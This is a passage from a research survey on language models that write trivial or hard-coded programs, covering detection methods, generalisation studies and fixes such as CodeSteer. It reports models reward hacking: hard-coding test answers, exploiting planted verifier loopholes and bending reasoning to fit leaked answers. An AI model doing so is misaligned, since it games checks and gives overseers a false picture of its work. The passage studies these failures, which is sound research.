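Gabor and colleagues tested a version of this method on contest problems by hiding 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem. Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were reward hacks, three were heuristics that worked only on some inputs, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. The hidden tests failed to catch three other heuristic programs, all written by Claude Sonnet 4, which passed every test because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly.

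A tester who examines only programs that pass the visible tests can miss some trivial ones. On three of the clear problems, Claude tried to hard-code answers but covered only a few of the tests, and its programs sometimes failed the visible tests too.

Renaming worked well on Helff and colleagues' train puzzles but does little here. If Ann, Bob and Cy become Dee, Eli and Flo, the correct chairs are still 1, 2 and 3, so `printed` still passes. A program that prints "Ann 1" would fail, but so would a program that really searches for the answer and has "Ann" written into its output line. Renaming suits the train puzzles better because a general rule about trains needs no names, while a seating has to list who sits where.

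### Comparing independently written programs

If two programs give different outputs for the same input and only one output is correct, at least one program is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use this to estimate errors without an answer key. They have a model write several programs for a task and run them on many generated inputs. Let I be the probability that two randomly chosen programs disagree on a random input, and E the probability that one randomly chosen program is wrong. Two programs can disagree only if at least one is wrong, which has a probability of at most 2E. Therefore:

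I ≤ 2E, or E ≥ I / 2

For example, two of the four seating functions return the old answer on the changed puzzle, and the other two return answers that differ from it and from each other. If a tester picks two functions at random and may pick the same one twice, 10 of the 16 possible pairs disagree, so I is 0.625 and E must be at least 0.3125. E is actually 0.75, since three of the four functions are wrong. Disagreement doesn't show which programs are wrong, and a majority vote would choose the old answer, which gets two votes while the correct one gets only one.

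Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and a hand-checked part of MBPP, generating ten programs per task and comparing their outputs on 1,000 inputs. Disagreement between the programs revealed 66% of the HumanEval tasks with errors and 69% of those in MBPP. When all the programs agreed, the average error rate on MBPP fell from 30% to 19%, so agreement was far from proof of correctness. For GPT-4o, comparing 50 programs instead of ten raised detection on MBPP from 72% to 81%, but took five times as much compute. Making the model's outputs more random also helped by making the programs more varied.

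This method detects wrong programs but not trivial ones. On the original puzzle, all four seating functions agree. If a model wrote ten programs that each returned the old answer, they would agree on the changed puzzle too, and the method would not flag them.

### Measuring reasoning effort

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) look for shortcuts in the reasoning trace instead of the program. They assume that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the task, so a model that exploits one should be able to answer early, even if it goes on to write a long, plausible trace.

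To test this, they cut the trace short at several points, much as Yu and colleagues did to measure the causal importance of reasoning, but they record the average reward of the early answers. If R(p) is the reward after a share p of the trace, the score is the area under the curve:

score = ∫₀¹ R(p) dp

A model scores 0.9 if it earns the full reward from 10% of the trace onward and nothing before that, and 0.1 if it needs 90% of the trace. Wang and colleagues flag a response if it scores higher than the same model's average before reinforcement learning.

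Researchers trained small models on tasks with planted loopholes. In some mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared at the start of the prompt, disguised as the problem's number. In others, the verifier accepted any negative number. In programming tasks, either the prompt included the solution with a request not to use it, or the verifier accepted any code containing the word `else`. To find out which responses depended on a leaked answer, the researchers replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed.

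One trained model had to count the ways to arrange seven books. Its trace reached the correct answer, 48, by stating that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, but that product is 96. The model evidently adjusted its reasoning to fit the leaked answer.

For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on leaked answers, the method reached an F1 score near 1.0 (1 means no missed cases or false alarms) in mathematics, while a 72-billion-parameter judge that read the traces reached about 0.7. In programming, the method scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter judge scored below 0.1. The method stayed above 0.8 when only part of the mathematics training data had a loophole. It couldn't assess one model that learned to skip the trace.

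Wang and colleagues also grouped responses by score and asked another model to compare the groups, which revealed the leaked answers. This result is weaker evidence that the method can find unknown loopholes, because the prompt had already said that hacking cases typically begin with hints.

The method measures effort, which doesn't always show whether a program is trivial. GPT-OSS worked out Robert's itinerary in its trace before printing it, so an early cut would have left it without the answer, and the score would have indicated real effort. A model could also write `search` with almost no reasoning and get a high score for a sound program. The method needs the full trace, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high scores during training would teach models to hide their shortcuts, but they have not tested this.

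### When several answers are defensible

Two honest programs can return different results if the problem is ambiguous. If "left of" means anywhere to the left, the changed seating puzzle has two solutions: Ann 1, Bob 3, Cy 2; and Ann 2, Bob 3, Cy 1. A search based on this reading returns both, while `search` returns only the second. Valentin and colleagues' method would report an error even though both programs actually search for solutions. Their claim that the method never raises false alarms follows from their assumption that each task has one correct function, but they acknowledge that descriptions in their benchmarks may be ambiguous.

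The looser reading also lets `generated` pass if the tester accepts any correct seating, because its answer to the changed puzzle happens to be one of the two solutions.

Programs can also all implement the same wrong reading. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes a task to remove all repeated connections from a network. Given the connections A–B, A–B and B–C, a program could delete both copies of A–B or keep one. An example in the task showed that both should be deleted, but all 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote kept one.

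Ambiguity can make it unclear what counts as cheating. In one of Gabor and colleagues' problems, each test accepted only a certain number of decimal places, which varied from test to test. An agent calculated the correct value and then hard-coded the format that each test required. GPT-5 classified this as reward hacking, but the human reviewers did not. Hard-coding was also far more common on the nine ambiguous problems, where it was hardest to label. Codex hard-coded answers on 44% of the ambiguous problems, compared with 0.7% of the clear ones.

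Filtering out ambiguous problems beforehand would help, but models aren't good at recognising them. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) tested models on clear requirements and ambiguous versions of the same requirements, and the models classified most of both as ambiguous. Only about half of the requirements they flagged were actually ambiguous, which is no better than chance if the test had equal numbers of each.

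A tester can avoid part of the difficulty by choosing a change that makes the old answer wrong under every reading, as "Cy is not in chair 3" does. A program that still returns the old answer has ignored the clue, and the tester can see this even if people disagree about the new answer. This test catches `printed` and `padded`, but not `generated`. It also requires a problem with clues that can be changed separately. For the question about the dogs, the tester would have to rewrite the passage and then decide again which fact would be most useful to know.

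## Do these failures grow on problems unlike the training data?

Changing a clue in the seating puzzle shows whether a program uses that clue. Researchers make similar changes to test generalisation, which is whether a model can solve problems unlike those it trained on. They can rarely measure how much a problem differs from the training data, so they use indirect measures. Models from 2023 and 2024 often did much worse on the less familiar problems. Newer models have closed the gap on some tests but not on others. But in nearly all of this work, researchers counted wrong answers, not trivial programs.

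### Four stand-ins for unfamiliarity

The table gives an example of each stand-in for the seating puzzle, along with other things that may change at the same time.

| Stand-in | Example | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| A problem newer than the training cut-off (the date at which a model's training data ends) | A seating puzzle from last month's magazine | New problems may be harder, or may closely resemble old ones |
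| A small change to a known problem | "Cy is not in chair 3" instead of chair 1 | The change may create an awkward special case or leave misleading hints |
| An artificially generated problem | Software picks the chairs and clues at random | Random problems may be longer and make less sense |
| A rare language or formalism | The same clues in PDDL | The language may have weaker tools, or may do more of the work |

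Of these, difficulty is the hardest to separate from novelty. A model might solve 90% of seating puzzles with three chairs and 40% of those with thirty. The larger puzzles are rarer in print, but they would also be harder for a person who had never seen a seating puzzle. To show that novelty matters, researchers have to compare familiar and unfamiliar problems that are equally hard. They can't judge difficulty by the models' scores, because those scores are what they are trying to explain.

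Rare languages have the same problem. In Bursuc and colleagues' tests, models solved a far larger share of tasks in Dafny than in Lean. Models may well have seen less Lean code of this kind, but Dafny's verifier also automatically finds many proof steps that a Lean user has to write out.

### Giving the answer to the old program

*Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues, April 2025) tested ten models released between November 2023 and March 2025. (This is a different group from the Yang and colleagues who named trivial programs.) Each model read a program and an input and predicted the output without running the code.

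The researchers used three sets of programs. GPT-4o wrote the first, 112 common list functions such as sorting and searching, which models have probably seen in many versions. For the second, software drew 100 programs at random from a small artificial language for handling lists and translated them into Python. The third set came from people's solutions to contests on LeetCode, a programming practice website. It had 184 problems from before all the models' training cut-offs and 190 from after.

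They then mutated each program by changing a single operator, keyword or number. They kept only mutants that ran without an error and gave a different output, and chose the one that executed the most similar lines to the original, so that the change didn't make the program much simpler. This function, for example, finds the position of a number in a sorted list:

```python
def find(numbers, target):
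    low, high = 0, len(numbers) - 1
    while low <= high:
        middle = (low + high) // 2
        if numbers[middle] == target:
            return middle
        if numbers[middle] < target:
            low = middle + 1
        else:
            high = middle - 1
    return -1
```

Given the list 2, 4, 6 and the target 6, a binary search first looks at the 4 in position 1 (Python counts from 0), then moves right and returns position 2. If a mutation changes `<=` to `<`, the loop stops as soon as `low` and `high` are both 2, and the function returns −1, meaning "not found". A model that still answers 2 has given the original program's output, which the researchers call reversion.

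The table shows the share of right answers on the original and mutated programs, and how often models reverted on the mutants.

| Model | Released | Common functions: original | Common functions: mutated | Reverted | Random programs: original | Random programs: mutated | Reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Nov 2023 | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% | 45.8% | 45.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 100% | 80.1% | 16.0% | 91.3% | 93.5% | 0.2% |
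| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Nov 2024 | 99.6% | 73.4% | 26.1% | 85.7% | 87.2% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 100% | 98.2% | 0.6% | 97.7% | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini | Jan 2025 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 0.0% |

Mutation hardly changed the scores on the random programs, which serve as a useful control, so mutated code isn't generally harder to follow. The older models' losses on the common functions therefore probably have something to do with how familiar the originals were. But no mutation changes a name, so a broken search function still looks like a search function, and a person skimming the code might make the same mistake. The random programs have variables called `v1` and `v2` and no obvious purpose, so they aren't misleading in this way. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of not having seen the mutant before from the effect of its resemblance to the original.

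Difficulty also affected the size of the loss. On common functions of around 15 lines, DeepSeek-Coder 33B scored 80 points lower on mutants than on originals, compared with its average loss of 54 points. It reverted 77% of the time on these functions.

In a second experiment, models saw both versions of a program, with no mention of mutation, and chose the one they were more confident about. o3-mini chose the original 97% of the time on the common functions and 51% of the time, close to chance, on the random programs. So it still distinguished familiar code from altered code, but the alteration no longer led to mistakes. With scores this close to 100%, the test also can't show whether longer or stranger programs would still cause mistakes.

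Reversion resembles hard-coding an answer from memory, because the answer doesn't come from the code the model was given. But the study didn't have models write programs, so it doesn't show how often they write trivial ones on either old or new problems.

### Newer questions and swapped words

DeepSeek-Coder 33B predicted 46.8% of outputs correctly for the LeetCode programs from before the training cut-offs and 34.5% for later ones. GPT-4o fell from 91.2% to 89.4%, and o3-mini scored nearly 100% on both. Mutating the programs lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 13 points on the older ones and 10 on the newer ones, so its small drop by date is not enough to show that it generalises well. Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues suggest that programmers keep using the same patterns, so new code may still resemble the training data.

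Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, had GPT-4o write programs for 1,191 LeetCode questions. It solved 77% of the easy ones, 64% of the medium ones and 48% of the hard ones. Among the medium and hard questions, it failed more often on newer ones. They conclude that GPT-4o was relying on memory, but LeetCode has only three difficulty labels, so a newer "medium" question could be harder than an older one.

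They also took 750 questions that GPT-4o had already solved and replaced one important word in each with a synonym. GPT-4o solved 93% of the reworded questions, and 91% when they replaced three words. Some of this loss would probably have appeared without any rewording, because language models don't always give the same answer twice and a score that starts at 100% can't rise.

How common the replacement word was in ordinary English made little difference. GPT-4o solved 95% of the questions when the new word was more common than the old one and 92% when it was rarer. The gap would probably be larger if unfamiliar vocabulary were the main difficulty. The study appeared in December 2025, but it tested no reasoning models.

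### One template, many numbers

A researcher can also vary a number in a template and see whether the model solves every version. In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson extend Turbulence, a benchmark they presented in 2025. It contains 60 templates for Python tasks, such as adding up the even numbers between two positions in a list. They filled each template with 100 sets of values and call the resulting questions a neighbourhood. They wrote the templates from scratch and kept them offline until after the tests, so no model could have memorised them.

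They tested 22 models from 2024 or earlier, asking every question five times at each of two randomness settings. This produced 1.32 million programs, which they ran on fixed tests and on random inputs. For each neighbourhood, they measured the share of all programs that worked, the share of questions a model solved at least once, and the share it solved all five times.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and a few others did well in most neighbourhoods, with a median of more than 95% working programs. But each did far worse than usual in 9 to 14 of the 60 neighbourhoods. Many weaker models solved some questions in a neighbourhood and failed on others that differed only in a number.

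Honarvar and colleagues argue that questions in one neighbourhood should be about equally easy. That isn't always true, because they deliberately included edge cases. One question asks for all elements of a list from index 0 to index 1, leaving out both ends. Nothing lies between the two positions, so this program is correct:

```python
def all_ints_exclusive(lst):
    return []
```

The program ignores its input and returns a constant, which is the right answer for every input here, though a search for hard-coded answers would flag it. A model that failed this question but solved neighbouring questions might have missed the special case. That would be a reasoning error, but unfamiliar numbers would not necessarily be the cause.

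*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, January 2026) controls difficulty better and covers models from 2023 to early 2025. In its basic problem, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers used numbers no larger than seven and asked each version at least 30 times.

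GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another. On average, GPT-4o got 59% right, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%, and most of the other models stayed well below 40%. Models often gave confident, plausible explanations for wrong answers. They did well on control questions about the same family, including one about the total number of girls, which has the same answer as the original question, so the arithmetic and the wording about siblings were not the obstacle.

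These swings show that the models were unreliable, but not that the failed versions were less familiar. Nobody outside the companies knows whether "three brothers and six sisters" was rarer in the training data than "four brothers and two sisters". The models were also answering in words, not code. A function that returns `m + 1` is right for every pair of numbers, so a model that wrote it once could reuse it without any swings.

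Two further results link performance on the Alice problem more directly to training data. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a month after the problem became public. The model was nearly always right on the original and on a version with Bob in place of Alice, but did badly on a similar problem with both characters, which the researchers had not yet published. They suspected that the original had leaked into the model's training data. To test whether a leak could have this effect, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its score on the original rose from almost zero to nearly 100% on most versions, and it also learned the Bob version, but it still did poorly on the problem with both characters.

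The Llama experiment is the better evidence because the researchers knew what they had added to the training data. It shows that training on one template can raise a model's score on that template without much improving its score on a similar one. The experiment used only one small model and measured only correct answers.

### Easy and hard problems in disguise

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, October 2026) varies difficulty and wording separately. It pairs 12 NP-complete problems, which have no known algorithm that is fast in every case, with close relatives that do have fast algorithms. One pair is about colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. With two colours, a program can colour one point and follow the links, because each point's colour determines its neighbours' colours. With three colours, most steps leave a choice,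 and the program may have to try a huge number of combinations.

The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each problem to hide its textbook wording, then revise it for up to ten more rounds, stopping once four other models failed to solve it. They automatically checked every rewrite against a reference solution and required that a separate model be able to solve the rewritten problem. Twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, then wrote programs for the originals and the rewrites. This table compares the originals with the final rewrites.

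| Problems | Original wording | After rewriting | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a fast algorithm | 86.0% | 56.4% | 29.6 points |
| NP-complete | 61.4% | 41.9% | 19.5 points |

Both difficulty and wording seem to matter. Models scored lower on the NP-complete problems in either wording, and rewriting the problems lowered scores on both kinds. It also narrowed the gap between them from 24.6 to 14.5 points, so the researchers suspect that familiar phrasing caused part of the original gap. That would make sense if textbook wording helps most when there is a standard algorithm to remember.

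But the rewriting did more than make the problems unfamiliar. The instructions to Gemini included stating limits indirectly, adding true constraints that don't affect the answer, and making a hard problem appear to have an easy shortcut. Any of these could mislead a reader who had never seen the original. The rewriting also continued until models failed, so the process itself caused part of the drop in performance. The final test used 12 other models, but some were closely related to the four used during rewriting.

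Three student programmers checked 480 of the rewrites and found that 20 (4.2%) changed the task or introduced an error. The researchers removed those 20, but the statements that nobody checked by hand, well over a thousand, probably include more faulty ones.

The study has no failure category for trivial programs. On the NP-complete problems, 44.1% of the failed test cases were crashes, 33.2% were wrong answers and 22.7% ran out of time. Nearly half of the crashes came from invalid code, such as programs that were incomplete or mixed with prose. Each program ran on many inputs, so one that printed a fixed answer would usually fail and count as a wrong answer. One that always reported "no solution" would probably count as a wrong decision about whether a solution exists. The study may therefore include trivial programs, but its figures don't measure how many there were or whether rewriting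 made them more common.

### Does training to reason carry over?

The mutation results suggest that reasoning models generalise much better than older ones, but the Alice results are less encouraging. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on the MATH-500 competition problems but only 59% on a version of the Alice problem about friends instead of siblings, and its accuracy still varied widely with the numbers in the problem. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends version. A score that close to zero seems more likely to come from one consistent misreading than from trouble with particular numbers.

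OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview did better, with averages above 70% and only weak swings, but Nezhurina and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models had trained on similar problems. They also acknowledge that their problems lack variety. A deficit on puzzles about Alice's relatives and friends might not extend to other kinds of reasoning.

Nezhurina and colleagues criticise the design of another well-known test, by Shojaee and colleagues (2025), because it changes the difficulty and the length of the solution together. The test used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three discs and 1,023 for ten. The rules are just as familiar with ten discs as with three. A model that fails on the larger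 puzzle may have lost its place in a long list of moves, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it can solve new kinds of problem. A short program can print all 1,023 moves, so a test that allowed code would measure something else.

This objection doesn't apply to the Alice problems because their solutions are always one addition long. Harder tests can't easily avoid it. Testing whether a model generalises to difficult problems requires using difficult problems, and a failure on those could come from either source.

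In *The Imitation Game* (September 2026), Zhang, Liao and colleagues tested whether training on one kind of problem helps with others. They report that models given raw programming-contest problems tend to recognise the format and try to reconstruct a remembered solution, which they call a "recall illusion". To discourage this, they removed the contest formatting and turned the underlying calculations into questions set in real-world stories. They ran the original solutions to record intermediate values, then used reinforcement learning to reward models for getting those values right as well as the final answer.

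After training, Qwen3-4B's average on six general-reasoning tests rose from 58.9% to 62.7%. One of the six uses the researchers' own kind of problem. Without that test, the gain is 2.5 points, and the two other small models gained 2.1 and 2.2. All three also improved at mathematics and coding, so the training carried over modestly to other tasks. Those tasks come from public tests that the models may have seen in some form, so they are not necessarily unfamiliar. The result also can't be applied directly to ordinary RLVR, which usually checks only the final output, because the reward here covered intermediate steps.

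### New theorems and elementary mistakes

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that models can solve new problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites formally verified progress that AI helped to make in 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. It also mentions a reported Lean formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. The progress on Navier–Stokes was new, so no model could have copied it from its training data.

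A model working on a formal proof has to succeed only once, because the proof checker rejects failed attempts. Someone with a one-off problem may have no such check, so it matters how often the model is right. Kelly and colleagues measured this in November 2026 with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four near-identical variants. The team tested 18 models without tools, six times on each question.

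The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged only 86% on a stricter score, the chance of being right on four tries at each of the four variants, or 16 answers in a row. For a question with c right answers out of six, the chance that four randomly chosen answers are all right is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(a, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from a set of a. With six right answers, the chance is 15/15, or 1. With five it is 5/15, or a third, and with three or fewer it is zero. The family's score is the product of the chances for its four questions, so a model that makes one mistake in a family's 24 answers scores 33%.

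Weak generalisation does not explain most of this gap between variants. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image, such as miscounting objects. On the mathematical and algorithmic questions, which were mostly text, the same five models averaged 96% even on the strict score. The original question in a family was also about as hard as its variants. A model that failed on one variant was only slightly more likely than usual to fail on the others, but different models often failed on the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same variant, which suggests that something in that question made it hard.

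A smaller group of errors does resemble reversion. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. These errors made up about 440 of nearly 59,000 answers, or less than 1%. The figure is approximate because a language model sorted the errors, and most of the questions gave little opportunity for this kind of mistake. Reversion therefore still occurred in late 2026, although o3-mini showed none in the 2025 code test.

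The overall scores probably understate how reliable these models are on ordinary simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had got it wrong.

### Harder, or just less familiar?

None of these studies shows that unfamiliarity by itself makes trivial programs more common, because they score predicted outputs, final answers or whether a program passes its tests. The older models made more mistakes on problems unfamiliar to them, but a wrong program can still be a real attempt. For example, a model that misreads a mutated function has made an error in reading code, which isn't evidence that it hard-codes answers.

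The studies that count trivial programs, or something close to them, offer more support for difficulty as the cause than for unfamiliarity. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini listed trains far more often on the harder puzzles, though the puzzles all have the same form. Harder puzzles might still be rarer in the training data, but nothing suggests they were a new kind of task for the models. The evidence from Project Euler is less clear because its later problems are harder, newer and less discussed. ReClor doesn't isolate unfamiliarity either, since its questions also leave a program little to compute.

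Familiarity may even encourage some hard-coding. A model can print a memorized answer only if the problem appeared in its training data, as the early Project Euler problems probably did. When a problem is both new and too hard, the model can only invent an answer. Less familiar problems could therefore lead to fewer memorized answers but more invented ones, and a single overall rate of hard-coding would hide both changes.

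The little evidence on rare formalisms also goes against a simple link between unfamiliarity and these failures. GPT-OSS wrote fully hard-coded programs only in Python, which it has presumably seen far more often than Z3 or PDDL. But Z3 and PDDL leave the search to a solver, which makes the model's job easier, and that is the more likely reason for the difference. As with the other stand-ins for unfamiliarity, familiarity and difficulty changed together.

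## What makes models write programs that do the work?

Researchers have tried to prevent trivial programs by training a model on better examples, having a second model review its code, and presenting the problem differently. Changing the presentation has had the clearest success so far. A model that never sees the times in a scheduling problem can't work out the answer in its trace and write a program that just prints it. This approach suits only some problems and would not help with the question about the dogs.

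### Training on corrected examples

In their 2024 study, Yang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning alleviated the failures they found, including trivial programs. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the ReWild trajectories and named the result TIGER-8B. The model is long out of date, but its results show how training data can teach a model the same fault it was meant to correct.

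Many of the trajectories contained mistakes. A model might write a program that crashed, read the error message and fix the program in the next step. Training on the whole record would also teach TIGER to write the broken program. To find the bad steps, the researchers assumed that a program was wrong if the model later revised it, and that the first answer was wrong if the model answered twice.

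They then trained two versions. For the first, they replaced each bad step with the later correct one, so the trajectory showed no mistakes. For the second, they added the original trajectories with the bad steps masked, so the broken program stayed in TIGER's input, but TIGER was not trained to predict it. In principle, this version could learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them.

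Training fixed several other problems. On ReClor, the masked version skipped the program in 3 of its 165 right answers, while GPT-4o did so in 28 of 174. The masked version also gave bare numbers on GSM8K when instructed to. When it had to choose the tactic itself, it still answered 70% of the ReClor questions correctly, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. However, TIGER had been trained on these tactics.

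The results for trivial programs are much worse. This table shows the number of right answers on the 235 ReClor questions when the models had the right tactic.

| Model | Right answer and a program | Also similar enough to the reference | Removed by the similarity cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER, bad steps replaced | 142 | 109 | 33 (23%) |
| TIGER, bad steps masked | 162 | 104 | 58 (36%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 199 | 167 | 32 (16%) |

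The cut-off lowered the masked version's score by 24.7 points, from 68.94% to 44.26%, compared with 13.6 points for GPT-4 Turbo. With masking, TIGER answered more questions correctly, but it gave five fewer correct answers with a sufficiently similar program. A low similarity score doesn't prove that a program is trivial. But the same cut-off lowered the masked version's score by only 2.9 points on GSM8K, so it did not write unusual code on every benchmark.

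The rule for finding bad steps probably explains part of this. It flags a program only if the model later revised it, and a trivial program usually runs without an error. The program about the dogs ran and got the response "feedback ok", so it would count as a good step under the rule. The three-model vote was supposed to remove such programs, but it probably missed some, and TIGER would then have learned to imitate the ones it missed.

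The study includes no scores for Llama 3 8B before the training, so the training may still have led TIGER to write fewer trivial programs. The experiment also doesn't rule out that training can work. It might have helped to use cleaner examples or a stricter verifier, like the one with renamed trains that kept a small Olmo model from learning to write lists.

### Asking for code, or for words

Telling a model to use code requires far fewer resources. In *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) compared seven existing ways to steer a model towards code or text, using 14 tasks and six models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. No method was best on every task.

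A plain request for code could even lower accuracy. The researchers had GPT-4o combine four numbers into a formula that equals 24, a task that a short search solves completely. It succeeded 23% of the time when told to answer in words and 5% when told to answer in code. But it succeeded 88% of the time with the standard instructions from AutoGen, a framework for building agents. Those instructions let the model decide when to write code.

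The difference was in the kind of code the models wrote. After a direct request, they often wrote programs that only restated their reasoning in words. Similarly, when GPT-4o-mini could run code as it worked, its programs did compute something, but it still searched for a formula in words. Given 1, 4, 6 and 12, it guessed (12 − 6) × 4 + 1, ran a program to evaluate it and got 25. It then guessed (6 × 4) − (12 − 1), which is 13. The older GPT-3.5 instead wrote a loop over the possible orders and operations.

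Writing code lowered accuracy on some tasks. On questions about dates, such as what yesterday's date was if a concert was postponed by a day, GPT-4o scored 88% when it reasoned in words and 64% when it wrote code. Chen and colleagues suggest that the code format restricted its reasoning. GPT-4o also sometimes chose the wrong method when it could use either. It multiplied small numbers in words and very large ones in code, both correctly, but it often tried medium-sized ones in words and got them wrong. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 switched to code at smaller numbers and made no mistakes.

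### A small model that reviews a larger one

The same lead author then developed CodeSteer, the system with the Symbolic Checker. Its small advising model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, first recommends solving the problem in code or in words, and GPT-4o gives a complete answer. The Symbolic Checker then flags code that looks too simple to do the computation, and GPT-4o writes a separate program to test its own answer against the problem. The adviser uses both results to either accept the answer or give new advice, for up to five rounds.

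The two checks catch different failures. If GPT-4o writes a program that evaluates a formula and gets 16 instead of 24, the self-check should reject the answer. If the program only prints a correct formula that GPT-4o found by reasoning in words, there is no wrong answer for the self-check to catch, and only the Symbolic Checker might raise a warning.

Chen and colleagues trained the adviser partly on pairs of recommendations, labelled by which led to a better result. A conversation that ended in round *i* earned this score:

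- 15 − *i* if the final answer was right
- −*i* if it was wrong

A right answer earns 13 points in round 2 and 10 in round 5, and an earlier recommendation gets the average score of the conversations that followed from it. Because a wrong answer scores −2 in round 2 but −5 in round 5, the adviser could learn to give up quickly. To prevent this reward hacking, the researchers used only pairs in which at least one recommendation had a positive score.

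The tests of CodeSteer covered 37 kinds of puzzle and calculation, nine of which the adviser had not trained on. The averages below are relative to the best method on each task, so they aren't percentages of right answers. The last column does give that percentage, for the task of making 24.

| Set-up with GPT-4o | All 37 tasks | Nine unseen tasks | Making 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 53.3 | 34.5 | 17% |
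| One choice between code and words | 77.9 | 72.1 | 43% |
| CodeSteer without the self-check | 75.0 | 64.2 | 57% |
| CodeSteer without the Symbolic Checker | 77.3 | 68.6 | 62% |
| Full CodeSteer | 86.4 | 81.3 | 93% |

The full system beat OpenAI's o1, which scored 82.7 by reasoning in words. Removing the Symbolic Checker lowered scores by 12.7 points on the unseen tasks and 9.1 points overall. Some of that drop may be because the adviser had learned to rely on the checker's reports.

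Having a model choose once between code and words produced most of the improvement. It raised the average from 53.3 to 77.9, while GPT-4o's token use rose only from 566 to 587 per problem. Full CodeSteer added 8.5 points but used 4,693 tokens, not counting the adviser's own. It took 63.8 seconds per problem, compared with 20.1 for the single choice and 8.2 for GPT-4o alone. When either check was removed, the rounds of advice did no better than the single choice.

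These scores all measure correct answers, and Chen and colleagues did not count trivial programs before and after. On the task of making 24, the gain probably reflects more programs that search for the formula, because GPT-4o was bad at finding it by reasoning in text. On a task GPT-4o could solve without code, it might write a program that only prints the answer and still get full marks.

CodeSteer also worked with other models, but not on every task. On five selected tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average rose from 29.1 to 92.0, and it went from solving no Sudoku puzzles to solving all of them. With the adviser, Mistral Large also solved every Sudoku, but its success rate at placing queens on a chessboard fell from 60% to 41%. The adviser had trained only on GPT-4o's answers, and all these models are now old.

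### Warning the model, or giving it more problems

Newer experiments change the prompt or the problem without changing the model. Amonkar and colleagues tested two warnings on all 2,000 of their combinations of problem, model and programming language. One warned against working out the answer and then writing code that only outputs it. The other warned against doing any of the calculation in the trace, and used the example of a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The model should describe how to convert the hourly rate to a rate per minute and multiply it by the minutes worked, but the program should calculate the $10 she earned.

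The warnings reduced the share of the trace spent on solving from 20% to about 14% but did not change accuracy. Most traces still contained some solving, and DeepSeek and Qwen solved part of the problem in nearly as many traces as before.

The effect on GPT-OSS's programs was larger but uneven. For the meeting-friends problems, the number of hard-coded programs fell from 40 to none with the first warning and to one with the second. For the blocks problems, it fell from seven to one with the first warning and to five with the second. But the number of partly fixed programs for the meeting-friends problems rose from 11 to 15 with the first warning and fell to seven with the second. In these programs, the code calculated the times but used an order of visits that the model had chosen in its trace. Counting only the hard-coded programs would therefore overstate how much of the work had moved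 into the code.

Amonkar and colleagues also gave Qwen and GPT-OSS five problems at once and asked for a separate program for each. They expected this to reduce solving in words, because a model could design one approach for all five problems but would have to solve each one separately. Solving per problem fell by 62%, but all reasoning fell by 61%, so the models had written less of everything. Accuracy dropped by 5.9 points on average and by 15 to 26 points on the logic grids.

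GPT-OSS's Python programs for scheduling problems were an exception. They were slightly more accurate with two, five or ten problems per prompt than with one. This gain may not hold for much larger batches, since the models in Adikari and Herath's study computed fewer of their answers when they wrote a hundred solutions into one class.

### Hiding the values

The most effective change was to replace every name, time and duration with a placeholder. The program gets the real values only when it runs. Suppose that Judy and Nicole want to meet for 30 minutes on Monday between 9:00 and 17:00. Judy is free all day, and Nicole is busy from 9:00 to 10:00 and from 14:00 to 16:30. The model would see something like this:

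> Schedule a meeting for Person1 and Person2 for D1 between T3 and T5 on Day1. Person1 is free all day. Person2 is busy from T3 to T1 and from T4 to T2.

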